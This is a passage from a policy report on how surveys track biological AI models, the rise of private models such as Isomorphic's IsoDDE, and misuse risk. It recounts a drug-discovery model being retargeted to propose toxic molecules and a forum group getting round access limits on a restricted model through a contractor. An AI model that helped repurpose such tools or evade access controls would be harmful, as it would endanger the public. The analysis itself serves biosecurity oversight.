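The kinds of safeguard also differ. Almost all the chatbots with safeguards have filters that operate while people use them. Among the 17 other models, one has such a filter, while 11 rely on changes made after the main training and six on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Openness probably explains part of this difference. A filter on a company's server works while the company runs the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

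An earlier survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards in 3% of 375 biological tools, so the rate seems to have been low for some time. It is less clear how worrying this is. Halstead thinks most biological models pose limited risk, and a model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve probably needs no biosecurity safeguard. The share of red tools with safeguards would be more useful than the 3.2% figure. Outsiders cannot calculate it, because the Index does not name its tools and Epoch AI does not publish its safeguard data. A government with access to both could do so quickly.

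### Checking the ratings

The names of the 57 tools are not public, so nobody outside the team can check the ratings by scoring the tools again. The developers of the 13 red tools do not know their tools are on the list unless the team has told them privately.

Manlangit and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find out which laws and policies apply to the kind of tool the Index had flagged. Without the tools' names, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. They started with 361 protein engineering models and could assign a country to 103 of them, of which 42 were American and 11 British. They acknowledged that this list was only a proxy for the Index's selection. They then withheld some of their own data for the same reason they thought the Index had withheld its names.

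Halstead argued that literature-based assessments are safer than tests because they uncover nothing new, but that governments should still not share the results publicly, since a collection of published findings can point people towards dangerous ones. If that is right, the public will never be able to check these assessments fully. A government could still ask a second team to score the same 57 tools in confidence and compare the two sets of scores. Close agreement would make the ratings much more credible.

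### An ageing list

More than half of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research, so a list compiled 18 months earlier would have missed them. The field as a whole was also speeding up. Chan and colleagues report that almost as many tools were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The Index is now more than a year old, so if the pace has held, it probably lacks about half of the tools that would qualify at the end of 2026.

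RAND concedes the point and calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive." The broader findings may stay accurate longer than the list of tools. Protein engineering, for example, could remain the category with the most red tools even after newer tools have replaced all the current ones. A government using the Index to decide which kinds of model to test needs only the categories, but it would need current names to contact particular developers.

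### What a paper can establish

A model's paper describes what its developers chose to measure. Most developers want to show that their model is good at something useful, so they have little reason to look for dangerous abilities. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a review by the body that advises the US government on science, found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological tools. When the literature contains no evidence of a dangerous ability, it is often because nobody tested for it.

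Papers can overstate or understate what a model can do. Evo 2 attracted a lot of attention for writing long stretches of DNA, but Chan and colleagues cite later studies in which its sequences failed to reproduce much of the large-scale organisation of real genomes. Developers can also underestimate their own model. For example, researchers partly restored an ability that the developers of an open genome model had tried to keep out.

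In both cases other researchers published the correction, so a team that repeated its review would have found it. This is a good reason to repeat assessments, but doing so helps only with models that other people can run. If a company describes a model in a technical report and lets nobody else use it, no independent corrections will appear, and years later the assessor will still be relying on the company's first account.

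Tests do not always give a clear answer either. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which novices who had help from chatbots were more than four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. In another study, with 153 participants, chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. The studies tested different tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but an official who had seen only one of them would have misjudged how much chatbots help.

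### Public percentages and private models

The percentages above cover only models that outsiders know about. If drug and biotechnology firms had built another 1,196 models and never mentioned them, the share of all biological AI models with open weights would be less than 12%, not 23%, and Epoch AI's database would look the same.

The Index's finding that capability and accessibility are uncorrelated is even more vulnerable to the omission of private models. If the most capable models in several categories were in-house, more capable models would tend to be less accessible across the whole field. The 57 tools in the Index could still show no correlation, because they would not include those in-house models.

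Those models might not be rated red even if they were added to the Index, because an in-house model would presumably score very low on availability, which would lower its combined score however capable it was. That result is right for a government worried about what strangers can download, but a government that wanted to know how far the technology had advanced would have to look at capabilities alone.

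Defenders of the public record can fairly answer that many decisions concern only models that people outside a firm can obtain. A government deciding whether to require safeguards on open releases, for example, is dealing with models that a survey has some chance of finding. Other measures do not depend on a list of models. Halstead wants every company that sells custom DNA to check what its customers order, and these checks help whether the design came from a public model, a private one or no model.

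But those checks have to keep up with what the best models can design. According to Zakaria, Microsoft researchers found that the screening software used by DNA companies could miss harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, which prompted work on better detection methods. Halstead had expected screening to need improvements as design models advanced. To judge how much improvement it needs, officials must know how capable the leading models are, and the public record can give only a minimum for that. The minimum is accurate if the best private model is no better than the best public one, but if the private model is much better, people who test their screening software only against public models will think it safer than it is.

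### The planned observatory

Because its list goes out of date, RAND is planning a Risk Index Observatory, which would offer summaries and charts on a public website and detailed dashboards and assessments to trusted government users. RAND wants the system to detect new tools almost as soon as they appear and to warn officials when a dangerous ability emerges. RAND is also designing a calculator for developers, who would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, then receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not certify a model as safe.

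As of late 2026, RAND still describes the Observatory as in development, and there is no sign of a public launch. RAND says it will "eventually" include the automated searches. For now, governments that want to follow this advice have the original Index, Epoch AI's survey and any assessments of their own.

If the Observatory works as planned, it should largely solve the problem of age. Government users would also be able to see the details behind the summaries, although independent researchers would still see only the public version. The ratings would continue to depend heavily on developers' own technical descriptions, so the Observatory would have as much need as the Index for the closer tests that Zakaria recommends.

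It would do less about in-house models. An automated web search can find a model only if somebody has put information about it online. A drug company that publishes nothing might use the self-assessment calculator on a private model, but it could presumably do so without telling RAND or anyone else that the model exists.

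## The view that the strongest models are moving out of sight

Some researchers think the best biological AI models will increasingly be in-house, because companies own the data that would improve them. If so, a survey that relies on automated web searches could find every public model and still miss the strongest ones, giving officials an outdated idea of what the technology can do.

The fullest version of this argument comes from Nikki Teran's two reviews for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) draws on conversations in late 2025 with 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. The spring review covers developments up to the start of April 2026, with a postscript on models released later that month. In the spring review, Teran writes that if improvement comes mainly from increasingly private datasets, advanced capabilities could become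 concentrated in a few well-funded companies, and outsiders might see less of them. In a commentary on that review, Teran (2026) is firmer about the data, writing that they are already becoming more proprietary.

### Why better models might need private data

The most widely used training data are public. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's database with known training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, and 93 used UniProt, a collection of protein sequences. Sixty-nine used ChEMBL, which records how small molecules affect biological targets. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than computing power does.

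These archives grew out of whatever biologists happened to be studying. Teran points out that public data cover common proteins and popular laboratory organisms well but cover most of the rest of biology badly. Laboratories also take measurements differently, and even one laboratory's results can shift when it changes its equipment. A model trained on the combined data may learn these differences instead of the biology.

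A company can avoid much of this by making its own measurements. If its model is poor at predicting how molecules bind to a certain kind of protein, the company can test thousands of molecules on such proteins using the same method. A lawyer at Isomorphic Labs told Legal Tech Monitor (2025) that the company had generated data for its models' specific needs since it began. Older drug companies also have decades of records, including records of failures. If a company makes 200 molecules and 190 fail, a published paper will usually describe one or two of the successes. The failures are also useful training data, and only the company has them.

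The company then uses the improved model to suggest new molecules, tests them in the laboratory, trains the model again on the results, and repeats the process. After several rounds, it has a dataset that targets the model's weaknesses and that an outsider would find hard to reproduce. It has the usual commercial reasons to keep both the data and the model private. If it described an early version in a report, a survey would list that version but miss the later ones.

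The loop can run across two companies. In January, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a partnership in which it makes the predictions and designs while Johnson & Johnson carries out the experiments.

Much of this still depends on people. Some automated facilities can make and test hundreds of thousands of AI-generated molecules a week, and OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But the experts Teran consulted said most automated laboratories can only repeat particular procedures. Teran expects continuous, automated cycles of design, testing and retraining to emerge in two to five years, and worries that the systems' abilities could then grow quickly and in ways that are hard to reverse. A slower cycle doesn't need robots, because chemists can run the tests and engineers can retrain the model every few months.

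The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that models need new data most. The experts in the winter review disagreed about this. Some told Teran that "we have all the data points we need" and lack only an AI capable enough to connect them. Others thought existing data too messy and incomplete for big advances. If existing data are enough, a university group with a good idea could match a drug company by using public archives alone. Otherwise, it would have to repeat years of expensive experiments.

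### Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine

Isomorphic's drug design engine, IsoDDE, is the best-documented example of a leading model that outsiders cannot use. Access has narrowed with each generation of this technology. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 fully open source but put restrictions on AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic. Isomorphic has released test results for IsoDDE but not the model itself.

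The results are in Isomorphic Labs' technical report of 10 February 2026, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) summarised them in an announcement the same day, and Endpoints News reported the success rates in the first row below.

| Task | Result that Isomorphic reported |
|---|---|
| Predicting how a drug-like molecule fits a protein, for the cases least like the training data | 50% success, against 23% for AlphaFold 3 |
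| Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, in 334 unfamiliar cases | 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3, and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2 |
| Predicting how strongly a molecule binds | Better than all other deep-learning methods on three public benchmarks, and sometimes better than slow physics simulations |
| Finding places on a protein where a drug could bind | Located a recently discovered site on the protein cereblon from its amino acid sequence alone |

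The result in the first row impressed outside scientists most. Earlier models often did well on molecules resembling their training data but badly on unfamiliar ones, where drug designers most need help. IsoDDE still failed on half of these hard cases, but it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate.

The antibody comparison with Boltz-2 is less impressive than it looks. No model can succeed more than 100% of the time, so a score 19.8 times Boltz-2's means that Boltz-2 made high-quality predictions in at most about 5% of cases. AlphaFold 3, which came out a year before Boltz-2, scored more than eight times as high as Boltz-2 on the same test. Antibodies were evidently a weak point for Boltz-2, so AlphaFold 3 is the better yardstick. The cereblon result is also weaker evidence than it would be if Isomorphic had published its prediction before other researchers made the discovery.

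Isomorphic did not disclose which models make up the engine, how they work or what data it used to train them. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that the company had not explained how it separated its training data from its test data. If some of the test answers, or close relatives of them, are in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing them. Walters said this happens easily with models that predict a molecule's activity, so the results on binding strength are the most open to doubt. Ramy Farid, whose company Schrödinger sells physics-based software and so has a commercial interest in how it compares, complained that the comparison with physics simulations lacked detail and could mislead readers.

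Other scientists accepted that the advance was large. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is building open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that it was on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but that "we know nothing of the details." James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, said the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2 and now leads Boltz, called them impressive. AlQuraishi and Corso both work on competing models, so they had little reason to flatter Isomorphic.

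Outside researchers could not check the results Isomorphic reported for IsoDDE. *Benchmarking* (Allueva y Álava, 2026), written for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, explains that biological models are hard to compare even when everyone can run them, because the field lacks standard tests. With IsoDDE, outsiders have no service to send inputs to, as amorehead points out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a researcher's newsletter. The same writer noticed that Isomorphic had given results for proteins and drug-like molecules but none for DNA or RNA. IsoDDE may be bad at DNA and RNA, or Isomorphic may still have been working on them, so a survey of what it can do would have to leave that entry blank.

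Isomorphic also said the results in its February report covered only some of the engine's capabilities. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told Scientific American that the company had built other versions, some for partners, that incorporate different data.

Little evidence supports Teran's use of IsoDDE as an example of private data driving progress. Jaderberg credited a mixture of computing power, data and algorithms. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, emphasised "real changes to the architecture" (the model's design) and said the company's data included public data, computer-generated data and data it would try to license. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, wrote that outsiders could not tell how much any private structures had helped. Corso doubted that they had been essential, because Boltz was making similar kinds of gains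 with public data.

IsoDDE is therefore good evidence that a leading developer has stopped sharing its best work, but weak evidence about why that work is better. The reason matters little to someone compiling a survey in 2026, because the model is missing either way. It matters much more for predicting whether outside groups can catch up, because a university group may eventually think of the same design but cannot guess the results of a company's experiments.

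Since February the engine has become more valuable, and Isomorphic has kept it proprietary. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, partly to develop the engine further. It reported positive results from preclinical work, done before tests in people, but gave no new scores for the engine. Less than a week later, Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, reported that the drug company MSD would supply selected proprietary datasets for a cancer project using IsoDDE. It is unclear whether Isomorphic will train the engine on those data or only consult them for this project. If it does train on them, the partnership will be a clear example of the process Teran describes.

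### Private models at Nabla Bio, Pfizer and in Shanghai

Nabla Bio, an American start-up that uses AI to design antibodies, also keeps its model, JAM, proprietary. According to Teran, it gave outsiders no access to its latest models as of spring 2026. Endpoints News groups JAM with Chai Discovery's Chai-2 and NeuralPLexer3, from the drug-discovery company Iambic, and notes that secrecy makes all of them hard to compare. Isomorphic reported some of its largest gains in antibody design, a field in which several of the developers that a surveyor would most want to compare have closed their models.

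These companies do at least announce that their models exist. Boltz's agreement to refine its models for Pfizer's exclusive use is better evidence for the role of private data, since Boltz already had a strong open model and Pfizer's contribution is data. Boltz's rival Chai Discovery is also adapting its models to Pfizer's data, to make a custom model for the company.

Pfizer's decision to pay for this suggests that it expects the refined versions to outperform the open version on its own projects, but drug companies have paid for plenty of technology that disappointed them. The refined versions may also be better only at the narrow tasks covered by Pfizer's records. For example, a model that has learned to predict how one family of compounds binds to one family of proteins could be very useful to Pfizer but of little interest to anyone assessing biosecurity.

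In China, the clearest example is a district, the Zhangjiang science hub in Shanghai, which brings together AI-driven molecular design, chemical synthesis, and studies in cells and animals. A company there can take a molecule from computer design to animal testing without sending samples across the country, which shortens each round of design and testing. Teran's source is an article about Insilico, an AI drug-discovery company expanding its work in China. Teran adds that China's streamlined clinical trial system could speed up this work further.

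This is good evidence that Chinese companies can generate useful private data quickly. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because Teran does not establish which models the companies in Zhangjiang use or whether they publish them. Teran also mentions that Alibaba may be moving from open to closed models to make more money, but that concerns its general AI models. The evidence that the best biological models are becoming private is therefore weaker for China than for London or Boston.

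Governments may also be making more of the field closed. A November 2025 White House order on AI for science requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for collaborators outside the federal government, and Teran takes this as a sign that even publicly funded work may not be open. Meanwhile, cuts to American research funding have left some university laboratories unable to start new projects, though they can continue existing ones. If the cuts last, then regardless of what companies do, fewer open models will appear.

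### OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies behind the leading chatbots have also moved into biology. On 16 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, as a research preview for approved users. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the non-profit Allen Institute. The model came with an add-on for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and databases.

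According to Teran, GPT-Rosalind did better than OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven biology research tasks in LABBench2. It improved most at designing the materials for molecular cloning, a standard way of copying pieces of DNA. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general model that also improved on its predecessor in biology. Specialised training seems to help with some tasks, but a restricted biology model will not necessarily stay ahead of general ones for long.

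In late 2025, Anthropic introduced software that connects Claude to scientific databases and laboratory notebooks. In spring 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that used AI for drug discovery, for a reported $400 million. By August, when it announced Claude's protein designs, it was withholding such research abilities from general users of its most capable model, Axios reported.

Teran thinks these products concentrate advanced biological abilities in restricted programmes for large organisations. That seems right about access, but these companies are much less secretive than Isomorphic about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both published biological risk assessments for the general models they released in April. Both concluded that their models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in developing a new catastrophic weapon. OpenAI's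 own documentation also reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was uncertain how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would resist attempts to get around them.

Isomorphic did not discuss misuse in its announcement of IsoDDE. The engine may well pose little danger, but outsiders have less information for judging that than they have for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has told the public about an ability that most users cannot try, so a surveyor can record that the ability exists. A drug company's in-house model may have a similar ability that the company has never mentioned or never tested for.

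Surveys are therefore more likely to lose track of specialised models that a company trains on its own experiments and uses to make its own products. They are probably not losing track of the most general models, because Epoch AI already includes the leading chatbots, whose developers publish long documents about each release.

### Who builds the best-known models

Universities built most of the models in Epoch AI's database, but companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable ones. Epoch AI infers that the most visible and influential models tend to come from industry.

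This partly supports Teran's argument. Companies can clearly build important biological models, and a survey that left out their work would omit a disproportionate share of the influential ones. But the exact split between companies and other developers across the full list is uncertain because many entries name no organisation.

But the notable list includes many leading chatbots, which come almost entirely from companies. If all 22 chatbots in the database count as notable, as is likely because their developers are well known, they make up about 30% of the list. Without them, companies would account for a smaller share of the notable models and might no longer be ahead of universities. A better test would compare companies and universities among protein or genome models alone.

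The criteria for notability also measure attention more than ability, and large companies have an advantage on several of them. A group at a small university might build a better model for one task and never get enough attention to qualify.

Secrecy, by contrast, lowers the count, because the list probably leaves out many models that companies have never described. The list can show that industry matters in the visible part of the field, but not how much lies outside it or whether the hidden share is growing. Detecting growth would require applying the same criteria to several years of models and checking how the companies' releases had changed. The sequence from AlphaFold 2 to IsoDDE shows such a change at one group of related companies.

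### Company hype and the open alternatives

Companies have good reasons to exaggerate. Isomorphic raised $5 billion nine months after publishing results that nobody could check, and critics of the industry call such announcements "science by press release". The company's progress with patients has been slower than its benchmarks might suggest. Endpoints News reported that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, once said its first clinical trials would start at the end of 2025, later called this a slip of the tongue, and by February was predicting the end of 2026. The trials had still not begun in mid-November.

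This delay is weak evidence against the model. Developing a drug involves chemistry, safety tests and regulators, and a perfect predictor of how molecules bind would not remove those steps. The missing details about training and testing are a better reason for doubt, because they could mean that some reported scores are too high. But the argument that the strongest models are moving out of sight would fail only if the scores were so inflated that IsoDDE was no better than the open models, and the scientists who build those models did not think they were that inflated.

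The possibility that companies exaggerate their models' abilities is also a weak basis for reassuring the public, because outsiders who cannot check for exaggeration cannot check for understatement either. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could describe a powerful model as a routine research aid, and people conducting a survey would have no way to correct the description.

The open projects are a more serious objection, and Teran acknowledges them. In December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. It combines abilities that used to require several models, works at the level of individual atoms, and runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor. Other researchers used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind their targets about as strongly as antibody drugs. Many scientists use Boltz-2, and Corso told Endpoints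 News in February that everyone would soon have a significantly better model. OpenFold, a consortium that builds open versions of AlphaFold, has released preview models and all of its training data.

Not all the movement is from open institutions to closed ones, either. Teran counts the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub's purchase of EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, among the signs that innovation may be shifting from universities to industry. But the Biohub is a philanthropic research organisation, so it has less commercial reason than a start-up to hide its models.

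So a survey of public models will continue to find capable new ones. Teran claims only that some of the most advanced work now happens in private, and that OpenFold's decision to publish all its data is unusual. Determining how far ahead the private models are requires direct comparisons.

Open releases also help the companies that share nothing. If the licence allows it, a drug company can download a new open model on the day it appears, compare it with its in-house model, and use whichever works better. It can also train the open model further on its own measurements, as Boltz will do for Pfizer. The university that released the model gets no such benefit from the company's experiments.

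## The view that closed models are the lesser danger

When a drug company keeps its models private, it hides them from surveys but also keeps them away from most people who might misuse them. If the point of mapping is to prevent misuse, the models that surveys miss may matter least.

Steph Guerra of RAND took roughly this position in August 2026. As Axios paraphrased it, companies already restrict access to many of the biological tools and much of the data they produce, and open tools and data, including those from universities, are more concerning. A natural extension of the argument is that surveys can safely ignore company models, but Guerra did not make that claim, and it needs separate support.

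### RAND's nine defences

Guerra was the lead author of a RAND report, published the same week, on preventing AI-aided biological attacks. It proposes nine measures to limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. RAND wants all nine because attackers differ. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the team described six kinds of attacker, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biological research is close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state, which other countries have to deter instead.

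A drug company that keeps its model private to protect its profits also keeps it from lone attackers, without any government having to pass a law. Openly released models and data lack this protection. Guerra told Axios that biological data are "freely out there" because biologists collect them to make discoveries and save lives. Guerra would keep collecting data on a large scale but use tiered access so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most open to misuse. Axios notes that restricting public data could slow research.

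RAND's report covers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, and it concentrates on preventing a release. It would not cover an in-house model that could help someone poison several hundred people, so it cannot show that closed models pose little danger overall.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A person who wants to misuse a biological model has to be able to use it.
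2. Few people can use a closed model, and its owner knows who they are.
3. Those few people are unlikely to want to cause mass harm.
4. Many capable models are open, and their developers can neither see who uses them nor take them back.

If all four are true, a closed model adds little misuse risk compared with the open ones. Leaving closed models out of surveys could still matter if surveys have any use besides finding models that strangers can get.

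The fourth premise is the most secure, since most of the tools that the Global Risk Index rated red are fully open.

The rest of the argument depends largely on how many people can use each model. Suppose that 2,000 people can use a company's in-house model, that 200,000 have the skill to run a comparable open one, and that the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. The open model then reaches a hundred times as many dangerous people, so the in-house model would have to help each of them a hundred times as much to be equally dangerous overall. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two groups is probably growing. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. If agents let two million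 people run the open model and access to the in-house model stays the same, the ratio rises to a thousand.

The calculation wrongly assumes that a malicious person inside a drug company is no more capable than one outside it. The insider may have a laboratory, years of training and colleagues to ask for advice. No one knows how much of the hundredfold difference these advantages cancel out, but they make who has access more important than how many people have it.

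### Who can reach a closed model

A company's own scientists have the easiest access to its closed models. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass the identity checks, permissions and monitoring that keep strangers out. There is no publicly known case of an employee using an in-house biological model to prepare an attack, but biology had an insider case before such models existed. In 2010 the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Malicious insiders seem to be very rare, but they are also the people most able to do real harm.

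Contractors increase the number of people who can reach a closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to vetted partners because of the model's skill at finding security flaws in software. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. The forum existed to gather information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had kept using the model, though reportedly not for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that the activity had reached its own.

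Secrecy has a real advantage, because a drug company's in-house model would attract fewer enthusiasts than Mythos did, and none if nobody outside knew about it. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because it thought the model was dangerous, and the restrictions reportedly failed within a day. A company that sees its model as an ordinary research aid may guard it less carefully. And the public learned about the Mythos group because somebody went to a journalist, which a person planning an attack would be unlikely to do.

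Partner companies get very different amounts of access. Boltz is refining models for Pfizer's exclusive use, so Pfizer's chemists will presumably be able to run them. Johnson & Johnson only carries out the experiments in its partnership with Isomorphic, so its scientists may never operate the model. No misuse through either kind of arrangement is publicly known. If it did occur, the two companies involved would have to determine which of them had been responsible for detecting it.

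The second premise, that few people can reach closed models, doesn't hold for those with many paying customers. Teran reports that a growing number of companies sell biological design through websites or programming interfaces, which makes the abilities fairly widely available while the weights and data stay hidden.

Some customers try to misuse such services. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that Anthropic had reported five cases of people who hid their location while seeking Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. The developer of an open model would never have learned of these requests, so the disclosure supports Guerra's view that open tools are the greater concern. But Claude is a general chatbot, and Anthropic has staff who look for misuse. The disclosure is less reassuring about a small design company that sells a specialised model and has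 nobody doing that work. It is also unclear how many such users Anthropic missed.

Theft of drug-company secrets is well documented. In 2018 the US Department of Justice announced that a former GlaxoSmithKline scientist had pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal the company's trade secrets for the benefit of a Chinese firm. Outsiders steal biological data too. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the 2023 breach of the genetic testing company 23andMe, in which attackers got into customers' accounts and exposed the genetic and ancestry data of millions of people.

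Neither case involved an AI model, but there is little reason to think that models are safer than other secrets. Most biological models are small, so a thief could copy one more easily than the much larger files of a leading chatbot. The Belfer Center adds that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules requiring developers to protect model weights. Like the developer of an open model, the owner of a stolen one can't monitor or withdraw it. The first premise also overlooks that in some cases a thief wouldn't need the model, because a file of its most dangerous designs would be enough.

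States have the most ways to obtain a capable model. They can steal one, order a company on their territory to hand it over, or build their own. The Soviet Union set a precedent for using the drug industry as cover by running much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also produced medicines. There is no public evidence that a state has used a drug company's AI model in a weapons programme. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain relatively little from AI because they are already capable, but warn that even a modest improvement could matter more when a state can combine it with specialist staff, proprietary data and automated laboratories. A large drug company may have all of these. Keeping models closed therefore does little against state attackers, which is consistent with RAND's advice to rely on deterrence.

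The argument holds up well for in-house models and lone attackers, but it is weaker for closed models that anyone can pay to use and for attackers with the resources to steal or build what they want.

### The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment

In the best-known case of a company's own model producing something dangerous, the scientists meant no harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small private firm that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on scientific trends that could affect chemical and biological weapons, invited the firm in 2020 to speak about how AI for drug discovery might be misused.

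The firm had no answer ready, and its scientists and their co-authors later wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us," as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, prepared for the talk by running a test. They set the firm's commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines and left it running overnight.

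In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the model scored some of these as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina told Scientific American that the work felt no different from the firm's usual drug search.

The results made both scientists uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list, or to make or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown the threat was plausible.

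Ekins told WRAL TechWire that the audience was nearly silent when he presented the findings in Switzerland. The team then reached a far larger audience with a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, and briefed the White House science office. The team suggested that developers offer such models through an interface the developers control, with code and data available on request. It also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

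The 40,000 molecules were predictions, and nobody checked how many were as toxic as predicted or how many a chemist could make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation based on this experiment could be premature. Elana Fertig, then at Johns Hopkins University, thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still help people make weapons faster. Chemicals also do not spread from person to person as viruses do, so a weapon made from one of these molecules would probably fall outside the scope of RAND's report.

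Guerra could fairly cite the case as evidence that open resources are the greater concern. The team used public data and a 2015 Mac, and Ekins told WRAL TechWire he was struck by how easy public sources and off-the-shelf technology had made it. If a skilled outsider could have done much the same, keeping the firm's model private prevented little.

The case is much less reassuring about whether companies know what their models can do. A drug developer has to learn what makes molecules harmful in order to avoid them, so the firm's model gained a dangerous ability along with an ordinary, useful one. If a surveyor had asked the firm in 2019 whether its model could design poisons, the firm might well have given an honest but wrong answer. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described the firm as "one very small company in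 a universe of many hundreds" and asked how many of the others had even considered misuse. Any that hadn't would have had no reason to monitor their staff for it, which makes it less reassuring that a company knows who its users are.

Other in-house models probably have abilities that their owners have never looked for. This one became public because conference organisers happened to ask and the firm chose to publish the answer.

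### What outsiders lose by not knowing

The danger a closed model poses now is separate from what outsiders lose by not knowing what it can do. Teran notes in passing that limited access may protect against some kinds of misuse but may also make it harder to see what the models can do. Even a perfectly secure in-house model could be the most important omission from a survey.

Officials may choose worse defences if companies keep what they learn from their models private. Guerra's proposal for tiered access depends on identifying the datasets that would be most useful for causing harm. A company that has trained models on many kinds of measurement may know which kinds gave a model a worrying ability and which made no difference. Without this information, officials have to guess, and they may restrict data that vaccine researchers need while leaving more dangerous data in public archives.

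Knowing about a closed model would also make later open ones easier to judge. If a company had found that a protein model gained an unexpected dangerous ability after training on a certain kind of data, a university planning a similar open model would know to check for it. Without that warning, the university might run different tests, find nothing and publish the weights. The Collaborations experiment gave other drug-discovery firms this kind of warning, though the researchers had to decide how much they could safely tell everyone else.

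Governments are not yet well placed to use this kind of information. In the RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) write that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in the technology. They propose "if-then" rules, under which officials would decide in advance what to do if a biological tool reached a particular dangerous capability. Some of the experts Teran consulted similarly complained that test results cannot guide policy until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. An official who learned that a drug company had a dangerous in-house model might therefore have no agreed response. But if governments adopt such rules, they will need to know when a model has crossed a threshold, and the first model to cross one may not be listed in any survey.

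That makes early warning the largest potential loss. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), an opinion piece published in September, called for layered defences "before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become undeniably advanced." In August, Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. This is reassuring about models that someone has tested against those thresholds, but it is weaker evidence about in-house models whose owners have never tested them.

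RAND's hardest defences would take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer. Suppose an in-house model reaches a dangerous threshold at the start of 2027, an open model reaches it two years later, and the defence takes four years to build. A government that knew about the in-house model could start at once and finish in 2031, two years after the open release. A government that waited for the open model would finish in 2033, leaving the public exposed for four years instead of two. If the open model followed the in-house one within a month, knowing about the in-house model would give the government a head start of at most a month.

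## How far closed models lead and how long the lead lasts

How much warning an in-house model could give depends on catch-up time, the time between the appearance of a closed model and that of an open one with similar capability. If catch-up takes a few months, a survey of public models is only slightly out of date. But a lead that comes from data nobody else has could last for years, and surveys would keep understating what the technology can do. Only a handful of cases are on record, and most involve Google DeepMind or Isomorphic Labs.

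### AlphaFold 3 and its open successors

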